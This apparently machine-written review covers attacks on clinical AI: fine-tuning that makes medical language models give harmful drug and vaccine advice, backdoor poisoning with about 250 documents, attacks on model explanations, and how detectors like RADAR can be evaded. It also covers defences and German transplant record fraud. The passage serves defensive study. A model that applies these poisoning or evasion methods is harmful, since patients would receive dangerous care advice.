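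Newer language models write advice instead of choosing between two labels. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied how these models are affected by altered fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small, specialised dataset. They used 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing, which GPT-4 shortened from an average of 4,042 tokens to 696. For each note, they generated a normal and a harmful answer to questions about Covid-19 vaccination, drugs and diagnostic tests. The harmful drug answer added ibuprofen and the blood thinner warfarin, a dangerous combination.

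The table shows how often four of the models made each recommendation, first after fine-tuning on normal answers and then after fine-tuning on harmful ones.

| Model | Vaccine | Dangerous drug combination | MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% / 20.4% | 0.5% / 60.2% | 45.5% / 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% / 2.5% | 1.0% / 77.1% | 21.9% / 85.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% / 12.9% | 5.5% / 94.5% | 46.8% / 98.0% |
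| Llama-2 70B | 86.6% / 2.5% | 1.0% / 80.6% | 18.9% / 83.6% |

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. In the study, newer models were no more robust, and Llama-3.3 was more susceptible than the Llama-2 models.

General medical exams would not have revealed the harmful training to someone who saw only the altered model's scores. Yang and colleagues gave three standard question sets to versions of GPT-4o trained on normal or harmful answers, and most scores differed by less than four percentage points. The largest drop was 6.5 points, on questions about research papers, but scores on that set also varied by 6.1 points among the versions trained on normal answers, from 61.6% to 67.7%.

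Unlike Joe's attack, this one has no secret trigger, so the harmful advice reaches every patient whose case raises the question. It also needs a much larger share of altered examples. Harmful recommendations increased with that share, and for CT scans and X-rays they levelled off only when around 75% of the examples were altered. A hospital could discover the change by asking about vaccination for a few dozen patients, if it knew what a clean version would answer. The clean version's answer isn't obvious, because Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine for only 8% of patients before any fine-tuning.

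These models also write plausible reasons for bad advice, whereas a risk model returns a number. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4 distinguished clean answers from harmful ones with less than 1% accuracy. Guessing would give 50% on an even mix, so the figure probably means that GPT-4 recognised fewer than 1% of the harmful answers.

Rewording the questions lowered the attack success rate on the fine-tuned GPT-4o by 43 percentage points on average. When the harmful training data already contained reworded questions, rewording lowered the rate by only 10 points.

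### Who could alter the training data

The number of records an attacker must alter affects who could carry out the attack. Lyu and colleagues had 14,068 training records, prepared from the same benchmark that Joe and colleagues used. If the two training sets are about the same size, altering 0.4% of the records means changing about 56, and altering 2% means changing about 280.

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026), Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues review 41 security studies and argue that an attack's success depends on the number of altered examples rather than their share of the dataset. They estimate that 100 to 500 altered examples are enough, however large the dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) supports this for language models. According to the survey *From AI-Generated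 Content to Agentic Action* (2026), about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

Yang and colleagues needed to alter a large share of the training data, but this does not necessarily contradict the argument from numbers, because their attack was not a backdoor. A backdoor's trigger hardly ever occurs in clean data, so few clean examples contradict the planted rule. Harmful vaccine advice, however, conflicts with every normal answer to the same question. The argument is therefore most plausible for backdoors. None of these studies tested it on a foundation model for structured records, such as Comet, which was trained on records from 118 million patients.

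Within one hospital, Abtahi and colleagues regard routine access by staff as the most realistic threat, including radiology technicians, pathology staff, people who document records, data analysts and research coordinators. An analyst is much better placed than a nurse to plant the backdoors that Joe and colleagues tested, because the attack changes outcomes as well as measurements. A patient who died on the ward can't easily be recorded as a survivor in the hospital's own chart, but in a file extracted for training, the outcome is a column that an analyst can edit. Staff can't carry out this attack if the hospital buys a finished model and never retrains it. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) lists scheduled retraining among the conditions for such attacks, along with access to the data and a lack of data checks.

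Altering a dataset can affect more models when the dataset is shared. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) warns that people can steer large language models by altering public training data, without access to the models. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an attack that could alter 0.01% of a public collection of 400 million images for about $60. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) found that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with misinformation made a model more likely to repeat medical errors, and that standard benchmarks did not reveal this.

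Health records don't circulate on the open web in this way, but researchers do share prepared copies. The paper on the detector RADAR, for example, used MIMIC-III data processed by Sun and colleagues. There is no sign of tampering there, but whoever prepares such a copy could affect every later study that relies on it. Small datasets are especially vulnerable to tampering. JIGSAWS has 39 usable suturing trials, so altering one changes 2.6% of the data.

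Hospitals can also train a model together through federated learning, in which each hospital shares updates to the model's weights rather than its records. In a scenario described by Abtahi and colleagues, one of 50 hospitals trains on 250 altered examples, 0.025% of the total, and privacy rules prevent the others from inspecting them.

An outsider who plants a backdoor by altering shared data must later get the trigger into a patient's record at a hospital that uses the model. An insider may be able to do both. The altered advice that Yang and colleagues studied works without this second step.

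Vendors have the most control because they choose the data and the training procedure, while hospitals receive only the trained model. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that one compromised supplier could affect 50 to 200 institutions. An attacker can also plant a backdoor without altering the supplier's data. In *TrojanTime*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this to time-series classifiers by training a finished model further on substitute data. Earlier backdoor studies had attacked classifiers of physiological and activity signals, according to *TimeGuard* (2026), but none of the experiments described here used surgical motion.

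Abtahi and colleagues describe their hospital scenarios as threat models, not documented incidents. Their estimate that an attack would typically go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months is also a judgement.

### The same prediction for different reasons

An attacker can also leave the training data and the prediction alone and change the reasons a clinician sees. The first such attack on models of sequential health records came in 2023 from Razmi, Lou and colleagues, in *Interpretation Attacks and Defenses on Predictive Models using Electronic Health Records*. They trained RETAIN to predict death from the hourly records that Sun and colleagues had prepared, and it reached an AUC of 0.92. RETAIN's contributions to the logit, one for each cell, serve as its explanation. The attack searches for an altered record that solves

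minimise α × (distance from a chosen false explanation) + γ × (total change to the record) + β × (penalty if the prediction changes)

The false explanation can be another patient's or the average explanation for patients with the opposite prediction. A patient whose high risk comes mainly from creatinine might then appear to be at the same risk because of heart rate.

RETAIN's contributions still add up to the logit, apart from a constant, so the explanation correctly describes how the model processed the altered record. The attack works because the model can make the same prediction for two similar records for different reasons. Class activation maps, which divide a skill network's logit in a similar way, could have the same weakness, but this would need separate testing.

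Razmi and colleagues measure success in three ways. The first counts how many of the K largest contributions appear in both explanations with the same sign. The second makes this comparison hour by hour and gives more weight to the hours that matter most. The third is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one curve would have to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. They calculate it for each variable over time and add up the results.

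Each measure is calculated between the new explanation and the false one, then divided by its value between the new explanation and the original. If six of the ten largest contributions match the false explanation and three match the original, the ratio is 2. A ratio above 1 means the attack has brought the explanation closer to the false one than to the original. For the Wasserstein distance, which is smaller for closer matches, success means a ratio below 1. A high ratio doesn't guarantee a close match, because two matches with the false explanation and one with the original also give 2.

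Looser limits on the size of the change made the attack more successful but also easier to detect. The attack mostly changed the latest hours of the record, as did the attacks on mortality predictions. RADAR caught every ordinary adversarial example against RETAIN but a much smaller share of these altered records. It looks for unusual signs in both the record and the model's output. An ordinary attack has to push the output across the decision threshold, whereas this one keeps the prediction the same and makes only sparse changes to the record.

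The first version of the attack often ended its search close to the threshold, where the prediction was right but had unusual confidence, which could reveal the attack. Razmi and colleagues then required a margin between the two logits, which made the output look more normal.

They also propose a defence that rebuilds each incoming record with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct clean records. RETAIN then explains the rebuilt version. Isolated large changes tend to disappear because the autoencoder reconstructs each value partly from surrounding values. In a test on 100 records, this restored the explanations better on all three measures than SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the record many times and averages the explanations.

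The attack used in the test was not designed to get past the autoencoder, so an attacker who knew about it might do better. The autoencoder might also smooth out a genuine sudden rise in lactate, since that too is an isolated large change. The comparison covers only attacked records, so it doesn't show how often the defence would distort the explanation of a clean record.

The reverse attack changes the prediction and keeps the explanation plausible. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, tested it with full access to both the classifier and its explanation method. On heart tracings, it produced the chosen wrong label in 95.1% of cases, compared with 94.6% for projected gradient descent, an ordinary attack. They also scored how well the highlighted parts of the signal matched a reference explanation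 (1 is a perfect match). On one artificial dataset, projected gradient descent lowered this score to 0.258, which might have alerted a reviewer, while the new attack kept it at 0.845. On heart tracings, projected gradient descent scored 0.639, almost the same as random noise that rarely changed the prediction (0.636), so checking the explanation would hardly have revealed even the ordinary attack.

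## Detecting and resisting altered inputs

A plausible explanation for a model's output is poor evidence that the input record is genuine. Other defences look for signs of tampering in the record, or train the model to be less sensitive to small changes. Hospitals also have simpler controls that need no machine learning, such as audit logs.

### How RADAR raises an alarm

Wang and colleagues built RADAR to protect a network that predicts death from 48-hour intensive-care records. Like the defence for explanations, it rebuilds each record with an autoencoder trained only on clean records. This training means the autoencoder tends to pull an altered record back towards the normal pattern. Two stacks of LSTMs process the hours in opposite directions, and an attention layer gives the rebuilding stage access to every hour, so long records lose less detail.

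RADAR then compares the incoming record x with the rebuilt record x′ in three ways:

- **Reconstruction error** is the distance between x and x′.
- **Prediction divergence** is the difference between the mortality model's outputs for x and x′.
- **Prediction uncertainty** is the entropy of the model's output for x′. If p is the predicted probability of death, the entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). It peaks at 0.69 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0.33 when p is 0.1 or 0.9.

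The system raises an alarm if any of the three measures exceeds its threshold. Suppose an attack raises a patient's predicted risk from 0.10 to 0.70. The autoencoder undoes part of the change, and the model gives the rebuilt record a risk of 0.45, with an entropy of 0.69. After the same process, the patient's clean record might have a risk of 0.12 and an entropy of 0.37. An entropy threshold between 0.37 and 0.69 would distinguish the attacked record from the clean one.

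The first two measures come from MagNet, an earlier detector for images. Wang and colleagues added the third, which accounted for most of the detector's success in their tests. This measure's drawback is that unaltered data from a patient whose condition could go either way also produces an uncertain prediction.

RADAR caught more than 90% of altered records, with thresholds set to let 95% of clean records pass. According to the paper, this pass rate applies to each of the three measures separately. If so, RADAR could wrongly flag anywhere from 5% of clean records, if the same ones fail all three measures, to 15%, if different ones fail each measure.

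The detection rate also rose with the size of the change. The tests used limits from 0.5 to 1.5, probably for the total change over all cells, since no single cell can move by more than 1. Wang and colleagues' own attacks needed an average total change of 0.52 to 0.79 to reverse a prediction. The largest test attacks were therefore two to three times as big as necessary, which made them easier to catch.

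### Reversing the flagged predictions

With RADAR switched on, the mortality model was more accurate on attacked records than on clean ones, where it was right 89.4% of the time. This odd result occurred because the model has only two possible predictions, and Wang and colleagues switched to the other one whenever RADAR flagged a record.

The attack pushes every prediction away from the true outcome. Suppose it succeeds on all 1,000 records in a test and RADAR flags 950 of them. Reversing those 950 predictions makes them all correct, including those for patients the model would have misclassified without an attack, so accuracy is 95%. Feeding the rebuilt record to the model without reversing the prediction improved accuracy by a little over 10%. Detecting attacks and reversing the predictions improved it by more than 60%, so most of the reported gain depends on the reversal.

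Reversing flagged predictions would be dangerous on a ward, because an alarm casts doubt on a prediction without being evidence for the opposite one. A model with three or more possible outcomes also has no single opposite to switch to. Wang and colleagues found that reversal did not lower accuracy on clean records, and they suggest that the model had often misclassified the clean records RADAR flagged. Reversal lowers accuracy on clean records if the model misclassified fewer than half of those flagged, which may happen with another hospital's data.

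Reversing the prediction when a record triggers the alarm also gives attackers a new method. An attacker could make a record look strange enough to trigger the alarm without changing the prediction, and the software would then reverse a correct prediction. Withholding the prediction and checking the record against its source would be safer.

### How many alarms would be real

Nobody has measured how often people alter health records to mislead a model. Suppose it happens to one record in 10,000. Among a million records, 100 are altered, and a detector that catches 90% of them flags 90. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 clean records. Only 90 of the 50,085 alarms, about 0.18%, are real.

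A unit that processes 200 records a day would get ten false alarms a day and a real one about every eight weeks. Staff who had investigated more than 500 alarms and found nothing would be unlikely to take the next one seriously. If the detector flagged 15% of clean records, the share of alarms that were real would drop to 0.06%. For half of all alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag only about one clean record in 11,000.

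The detector would be more useful where tampering is common. If one record in 20 were altered, as might be true among disputed insurance claims, almost half the records it flagged would be altered ones.

### Attackers who know the detector

Wang and colleagues designed one attack to be harder to detect, but even that attack did not use RADAR. An attacker with a copy of RADAR could add its three measures to the search as penalties and follow the gradients through both the autoencoder and the mortality model. Wang and colleagues did not test this, so the 90% applies only to attacks that don't use RADAR.

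Sardar, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-aware adversarial defense with explainable AI for adversarial robustness in AI model*, tested a detector against an attacker who knew about it. They converted each record into a line of text and trained language models to predict income from census records and death in hospital from MIMIC-IV admissions. They added noise during training to protect the privacy of the people in the data. Their main attack changes fields that should have little effect on the prediction, such as ethnicity or type of insurance, and uses only combinations of values that are plausible in real records.

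The detector combines two scores. One measures how unusual the model's internal summary of the record is. The other measures whether the model divides its attention between important and unimportant fields in the usual proportion. The table gives the AUC for telling altered census records from clean ones.

| Detector | Projected gradient descent | Plausible changes | Plausible changes by an attacker who knows the attention check |
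|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual summary only | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Attention check only | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Both combined | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

The first score detects crude changes but misses most plausible ones, while the attention check does better on plausible changes. The combination works well unless the attacker keeps the attention proportions normal. Sardar and colleagues then measured attention at a randomly chosen layer, which raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.86. They did not report an attack designed to evade the random choice as well.

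A detector trained on examples of projected gradient descent recognised that attack with an AUC of 0.92 but scored 0.58 on plausible changes, close to guessing. This supports the decision to train RADAR on clean records alone.

The detectors ranked in the same order on MIMIC-IV, although the paper gives the full table only for the census data. The paper's success rates for each outcome imply that about 24% of the successful attacks on MIMIC-IV involved patients who died, but its text gives the share as 68%.

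### Training on the worst case

A detector leaves the model as fragile as before. Switching to another architecture is not a dependable remedy either, since a transformer was the easiest target for altered diagnosis codes. Adversarial training changes how the model learns. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, give the standard form of the problem:

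minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum finds the change δ, within the limit ε, that maximizes the model's loss L on a training record x with the correct label y. The outer minimum adjusts the weights θ to reduce that loss. Training alternates between these two steps.

In the earlier linear risk score with 912 inputs, the worst small change raised the logit by 0.912, enough to reverse the prediction for a patient whose logit was −0.5. If adversarial training reduced the average absolute weight from 0.05 to 0.02, the same attack would add only 0.36, too little to reverse the prediction.

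Adversarial training penalizes every weight, so an input keeps a large weight only if it helps the prediction enough to justify the added exposure to attack. Many weak inputs can together improve ordinary predictions, but this training tends to discard them, which is one reason robustness can reduce accuracy on unaltered data.

No formula gives the worst input change for a deep network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent. With ten attack steps, each training step needs about ten extra gradient computations. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (2025) instead proposes data augmentation, which trains the network on varied copies of each series. This method needed less than a third of the computing time and, in most tests, was more accurate under attack than the other defences.

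Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, compared several defences on PTB-XL, a public collection of heart tracings. They used the smooth attack that Han and colleagues designed to look natural.

| Defence | F1 score, clean | F1 score, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Median filter | 0.796 | 0.541 |
| Denoising network | 0.801 | 0.384 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| CPR, which concentrates on the heartbeat waves | 0.793 | 0.632 |
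| Adversarial training | 0.795 | 0.712 |

Adversarial training worked best and barely reduced performance on clean tracings, but it had an advantage because Jia and Liao trained the network on the same kind of attack they used in the test. The denoising network did worse than no defence. Jia and Liao attribute this to the network preserving smooth alterations, which look like part of the signal.

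The undefended network's F1 score was only 0.546 on unaltered tracings from a different dataset, a drop nearly as large as the one the attack caused.

Training against one attack may leave a model vulnerable to another. *SCAR* (2025) introduces an attack that visibly redraws a heart tracing to resemble a different condition. Networks trained against another attack, projected gradient descent, resisted this one with a robustness of 90.2%. But networks trained on the redrawn tracings had a robustness of 2.98% against projected gradient descent, no better than the 4.1% of an ordinary network. Training on both attacks gave a robustness of 90.2% and an accuracy of 71.2% on unaltered tracings. The robustness figure is higher than the accuracy, so it probably counts only tracings that the network had classified correctly before the attack.

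There is less research on health records. *Adversarial Robust Federated Learning for Secure Mortality Risk Prediction* (2026) applies min-max adversarial training to a mortality model that several hospitals train by federated learning. Combining the two makes sense because a single hospital rarely records enough deaths for a model to learn from. But adversarial training protects only against altered inputs, so a dishonest hospital could still submit harmful updates.

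### Networks that fail differently

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, which makes an attack harder because one change has to mislead most of them. Han and colleagues' attack changed 74% of a single network's correct outputs. At the same attack strength, an ordinary ensemble tested by Wiedeman and Wang was still right for 69% of recordings, but at five times that strength it was right for 3%. Networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same fragile patterns, so a strong attack misleads them all.

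Wiedeman and Wang therefore used two methods to train networks to rely on different patterns. Decorrelation uses linear regression to predict the values in one network's last hidden layer from another network's values. The better the regression fits, the larger the penalty during training. Fourier partitioning splits each tracing into frequency bands and gives each band to a different network. Decorrelation added about ten minutes to a training time of nearly six hours per network, and partitioning added almost no time.

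The experiments used the PhysioNet dataset, which has one channel and four classes, and the CPSC dataset, which has 12 channels and nine classes. The attacker had full access to every network in the ensemble. The table shows accuracy on clean tracings and on tracings altered by projected gradient descent at the second-lowest of four strengths.

| Ensemble | PhysioNet, clean | PhysioNet, attacked | CPSC, clean | CPSC, attacked |
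|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.82% | 2.81% | 80.28% | 13.46% |
| Decorrelated and partitioned | 85.58% | 5.63% | 80.28% | 8.76% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.35% | 53.34% | 58.37% | 21.75% |
| Decorrelated and adversarially trained | 80.07% | 58.62% | 58.06% | 33.96% |

On CPSC, adversarial training raised performance by 8 percentage points under attack but lowered it by 22 on clean tracings. A hospital would accept this trade-off only if it expected attacks on most of its recordings. Wiedeman and Wang attribute the drop to the larger input, which requires bigger networks and longer training.

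Decorrelation with partitioning hardly improved accuracy under attack, and accuracy fell on CPSC. Its benefit is higher uncertainty when the ensemble is wrong. Wiedeman and Wang measure uncertainty as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. If one network gives a probability of 0.9 and another gives 0.1, the average is 0.5, and the uncertainty is 0.69 − 0.33 = 0.36. If both give 0.5, the uncertainty is zero, because the measure reflects only disagreement between the networks.

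A useful ensemble is certain when it is right and uncertain when it is wrong. Averaged over all thresholds for "uncertain", the ordinary ensemble did this for 17% of the attacked PhysioNet tracings in the table, and the decorrelated, partitioned one for 68%. On clean CPSC tracings, however, the ordinary ensemble did better, with 78% against 72%, although the two were equally accurate.

Wiedeman and Wang also simulated a clinic in which the ensemble handles the cases it is most certain about and clinicians are assumed to handle the rest without error. When half the CPSC tracings were attacked, the decorrelated, partitioned ensemble made the fewest mistakes. On clean CPSC tracings, the ordinary ensemble did slightly better. Hospitals are unlikely to face attacks on anywhere near half their tracings, so the result on clean data matters more for routine use.

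Searches found no published defence tested on deliberately altered surgical motion. The nearest work is *Video-based Surgical Skill Assessment Using Dynamics-and-Uncertainty-Aware Tree-based Gaussian Process Classifier* (2026), whose skill classifier takes uncertainty into account. A training programme could send trials with uncertain ratings to a human rater, but an attack might produce a wrong rating with high certainty.

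### Proofs that a prediction will not change

Certified robustness is a proof that no change within a stated bound alters the model's output. Adversarial training offers no such guarantee, because a stronger search might still find a harmful change. The usual way to certify large networks is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each and takes a vote. A small change to the input only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority.

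For two outcomes and normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the guaranteed radius in L2 distance is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is a cautious estimate of the winning share of the vote and Φ⁻¹ converts it into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.05 and p = 97.7%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 and the radius is 0.10. This covers a change of just under 0.10 in one cell of a 912-cell record, or of about 0.003 in every cell. It does not cover the largest changes in the attack by Sun and colleagues, which approached 0.15 in a single cell.

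The guaranteed radius is small compared with the noise needed to obtain it. Noise of 0.05 in each of 912 cells has a typical L2 size of 1.5, fifteen times the radius. The model has to predict well despite that noise, and adding more eventually destroys the information it needs. Dong and colleagues found that smoothing performs only modestly on time-series classification. They improved it by training one network with random parts of the series hidden, then averaging its outputs over several fixed patterns of hidden parts. This makes the vote more consistent and so enlarges the radius, without the need to train several networks. The gains were clear for convolutional and attention networks.

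L2 distance is also a poor measure for signals that shift in time. A slightly late heartbeat can look like a large change at every sample. Dynamic time warping accounts for such shifts by matching each point with a nearby point in the other series before adding up the differences. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, produced the first certificates for this distance. They tested three anomaly detectors on eight datasets, none of them health records, and ran each detector on 1,000 noisy copies of every input.

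The share of inputs with a guarantee ranged from 10.56% to 99.86%. The highest figure belongs to a credit-card fraud detector whose F1 score fell from 0.192 to 0.003 with the defence, so its answers were stable but almost useless. Other combinations did much better. For one detector on spacecraft data, the F1 score rose from 0.794 to 0.961, and 51% of inputs had a guarantee. Liu and colleagues leave classification, the task of most clinical models, to future work.

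Calculating the range of values that each part of the network could take can also prove stability, without noise. In an LSTM, the range for one hour feeds into the next, so small overestimates build up over 48 hours until the calculated range is too wide to prove anything. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) reduce this problem by splitting the ranges into smaller pieces at the time steps that matter most. Their method verified more inputs, but they tested it on small images and pen strokes.

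A certificate also has a clinical limit because it guarantees the same output for every change within the bound, including real changes in the patient. If a model is certified to give the same output despite a lactate rise of a given size, its output will also stay the same when that rise occurs because a patient is getting worse.

### Checks outside the model

Ordinary controls protect the data whichever model uses it. The table lists these controls and the model defences. For each, it gives one attack that the measure would probably stop or expose and one that it would miss.

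| Defence | Would stop or expose | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | large changes to vital signs that reverse a prediction | changes chosen to keep all three alarm measures low |
| Adversarial training | gradient attacks within the trained limit | a backdoor planted in the training data |
| Certified smoothing | any change within the proven radius | a false reading outside the radius |
| Decorrelated ensemble | an example computed against one network | a strong attack on all the networks that leaves them in agreement |
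| Audit log | a diagnosis code replaced in the chart | malware that alters only the copy sent to the model |
| Range check | a lactate of 4.6 entered as 46 | 27 small changes, each within the normal range |
| Consistency check | carbon dioxide raised while pH stays the same | one bronchitis code exchanged for another |
| Repeat measurement | a falsified current sodium result | a false diagnosis from an earlier visit |
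| Query limit | a search that needs hundreds of predictions | an example prepared on a substitute model |

An audit log records who changed an entry, when, and what it was before. Staff can use it to restore the original, and it may deter anyone whose name would appear in it, but it can't prevent changes by itself. Wiedeman and Wang describe malware that intercepts a signal just before analysis, which would leave the chart and its log untouched. Software could catch this by comparing the model's input with the stored record. The comparison has to cover the grid of numbers that preprocessing produces, because an attacker could also change values after that step.

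Consistency checks are harder to evade than range checks because they limit which values can appear together. For surgical motion, they would expose an alteration that makes the movement jittery, but not one whose values were carefully recalculated to stay consistent. Their alarms are also easier to investigate. If a check flags pH and carbon dioxide, staff know which values to examine, while a high reconstruction error may reflect hundreds of cells.

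A repeat blood test gives staff evidence that the attacker doesn't control, as long as they take a new sample instead of rereading the stored result. The new test can't recover the value from 20 hours earlier, and the patient's true level may have changed since then. In surgical training, a trainee can repeat the exercise in front of a supervisor, which would also expose someone who had submitted another person's recording.

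Query limits can slow attackers who learn from the model's answers. The plausible-change attack by Sardar and colleagues needed an average of 431 queries per MIMIC-IV record, or 241 when the attacker knew which fields the privacy training had made more influential. A limit of 100 queries a day per user would delay such an attacker by a few days, or less if the attacker used several accounts. The limit would hardly affect doctors, who have little reason to request 100 predictions for slightly different versions of one patient's record. For the same reason, checking logs for near-identical queries may expose more attacks than the limit prevents.

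Hospitals should test these controls together with the model. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* cites a 2019 proposal by Wiens and colleagues that would require adversarial testing before a clinical model is deployed. Under the proposal, a model would not have to withstand the strongest known attack, but deploying it without any adversarial testing would be unacceptable. The test should include an attacker who knows which checks the hospital runs, because staff and vendors often know this.

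## Deliberate tampering and ordinary errors in hospital data

The attacks in the experiments need someone with access to the data and a reason to change it. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, looked for such people in American medical billing, where insurers increasingly use machine learning to screen claims. Their argument is strong for billing but weaker for bedside care, where someone who can edit a record can often change a patient's care without misleading any model.

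### Codes chosen to get a claim paid

American insurers use the codes that a doctor or hospital submits to decide whether to pay for a visit. Some providers upcode, which means billing for a related but more expensive service than the one they performed. Others submit only true codes but choose them for their effect on the insurer's decision. Finlayson and colleagues cite advice on the website of the Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse the combination. The Society recommended billing for the diseases that make up the syndrome, such as hypertension.

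Finlayson and colleagues expect the same incentives to favour software that automatically finds profitable combinations of codes, much as FEAT searches for codes that change a heart-failure prediction. They also describe possible attacks outside billing. A doctor certain that a patient needs a strong opioid could add phrases or codes to get the prescription past an insurer's risk model. A company testing a drug could alter the readings from patients' wearable sensors after treatment, which would be an attack on a medical time series.

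When Finlayson (2019) wrote *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, nobody had found an advanced adversarial attack in health care. According to the FAQ, providers instead mostly tried different billing codes and kept the ones that insurers accepted. Hospitals spend up to $99,000 per doctor per year on billing. Finlayson argues that trying codes this way already counts as an adversarial attack, under a definition based on why someone crafted an input rather than how subtle the change is.

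Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects that people also change inputs to correct a system's mistakes, and calls such changes workarounds. Slee cites the legal scholar Jennifer Raso, who studied welfare offices in Ontario. She found that caseworkers learned to enter clients' details so that a rule-based scoring system produced decisions closer to their own reading of the client's needs and the law. The same edit can be an attack or a workaround. Telling them apart requires knowing the right answer, which is often uncertain in medicine.

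Slee therefore criticises a control that Finlayson and colleagues propose. A hospital would store a digital fingerprint of each image or measurement when it is captured, then compare it with the data that reaches the model. This would stop workarounds as well as attacks, removing some of the doctor's discretion. The criticism is fair for images and sensor readings. It is weaker for diagnosis codes, because a fingerprint made when the doctor enters a code will match whatever code the doctor chose. For the same reason, the control would do little against upcoding.

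Codes entered for payment can also mislead models built for other purposes. *Fourteen years of manifestations and factors of health insurance fraud, 2006–2020*, a review of published cases, describes a nurse who billed for an office visit when the patient had only come for a tetanus booster. The billing codes included back pain, which the patient denied having. A risk model that uses insurance claims would treat that diagnosis as real. Low back pain was also one of the codes MedAttacker replaced to lower a patient's heart-failure score.

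### Changing care directly

A doctor who can falsify a laboratory result on a ward can usually also change an order or a dose. The mortality model only advises the staff who make the decisions, so misleading it is an indirect way to influence them. Finlayson largely agrees. In the FAQ, he considers it unlikely that people will use adversarial attacks to hurt patients, and points out that researchers have known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade but few people have wanted to do it. He ranks the attacks "nowhere close" to the biggest concern about machine learning in medicine. The problems he thinks of first include the use of models on patients unlike those in their training data.

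A criminal case in Texas concerns alleged direct tampering with patient records. According to *Houston transplant doctor indicted for making false statements in patients' medical records* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, 2026), a surgeon made false statements in the records of patients waiting for a liver, which left them unable to receive organ offers. Many allegedly remained ineligible for months without their knowledge or that of others on their care teams. The surgeon faces five counts and is presumed innocent. *Former Memorial Hermann transplant physician accused of falsifying patient records* (Parker, Saavedra and Martinez, 2026) reported that the surgeon was due back in federal court that August. The charges mention no AI model. If they are true, ordinary access to the record was enough to cut patients off from treatment.

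Someone has more reason to mislead a model if they control the data but not the decision. A doctor, for example, can't approve an insurance claim or award a patient a donated liver, but does supply the information others use to make those decisions.

### The German liver transplants

In Germany, this led to real manipulation of a risk model. The MELD score estimates the risk that a patient with end-stage liver disease will die within three months, and Germany has used it to allocate livers since 2006. *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver Disease (MELD) diagnostics* lists its three inputs as bilirubin, creatinine and the INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots. Because dialysis changes the creatinine level in the blood, the rules replace the measured creatinine with 4.0 mg/dl if a patient has had at least two dialysis sessions in the past week.

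The original formula, with bilirubin and creatinine in mg/dl, is

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

A patient with a bilirubin of 3.0, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1.0 has a MELD score of 15, on a scale from 6 to 40. If someone falsely records two dialysis sessions, the creatinine value used in the formula becomes 4.0. That adds 9.57 × ln 4, or about 13 points, and raises the score to 28.

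Zeier (2021), in *The Silence of Organizations*, writes that some German transplant centres manipulated the variables behind the score around 2012 so that their patients received livers sooner. Inspectors found signs of systematic and deliberate misstatements at centres in Göttingen, Leipzig, Munich and Münster, according to DRZE's *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers*. Some concerned laboratory results and others the need for dialysis. Prosecutors said the Leipzig clinic had wrongly listed some 37 patients as needing dialysis, The Irish Times reported in *Doctors suspended over suspected falsified dialysis records*. However, a court acquitted the former head of transplant surgery in Göttingen of all charges in 2015, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice later confirmed the acquittal.

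These cases resemble the attack on survival models by Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues, where altered records reorder a queue of patients. The scoring formula is public, so anyone could calculate how a false entry would change the score, which amounts to white-box access. But the false entries were not small, and choosing them did not require an algorithm. The score was correct for the data entered, so accurate records would have helped the patients who were overtaken on the list, but a more robust model would not.

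There is no known confirmed case of anyone misleading a clinical risk model with the kind of attack used in the experiments, a small input change computed to reverse the model's output. Yang and colleagues suggest that drug companies or health care providers could profit from altered medical language models, but their evidence comes from the laboratory. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no attack has happened, because a successful one would look like an ordinary entry and few people are looking for one.

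Finlayson and colleagues suggest why subtle attacks might come later. Suppose an insurer pays for removing a mole only if a classifier calls the photograph malignant. A dishonest clinic would first send a photograph of another patient's mole. It would need to alter the right photograph imperceptibly only once the insurer began checking whose mole it was. By this reasoning, German hospitals did not need subtle changes while plain false entries worked. The authorities have monitored all the transplant centres regularly since 2012, which makes plain false entries riskier.

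### A trainee who needs a better score

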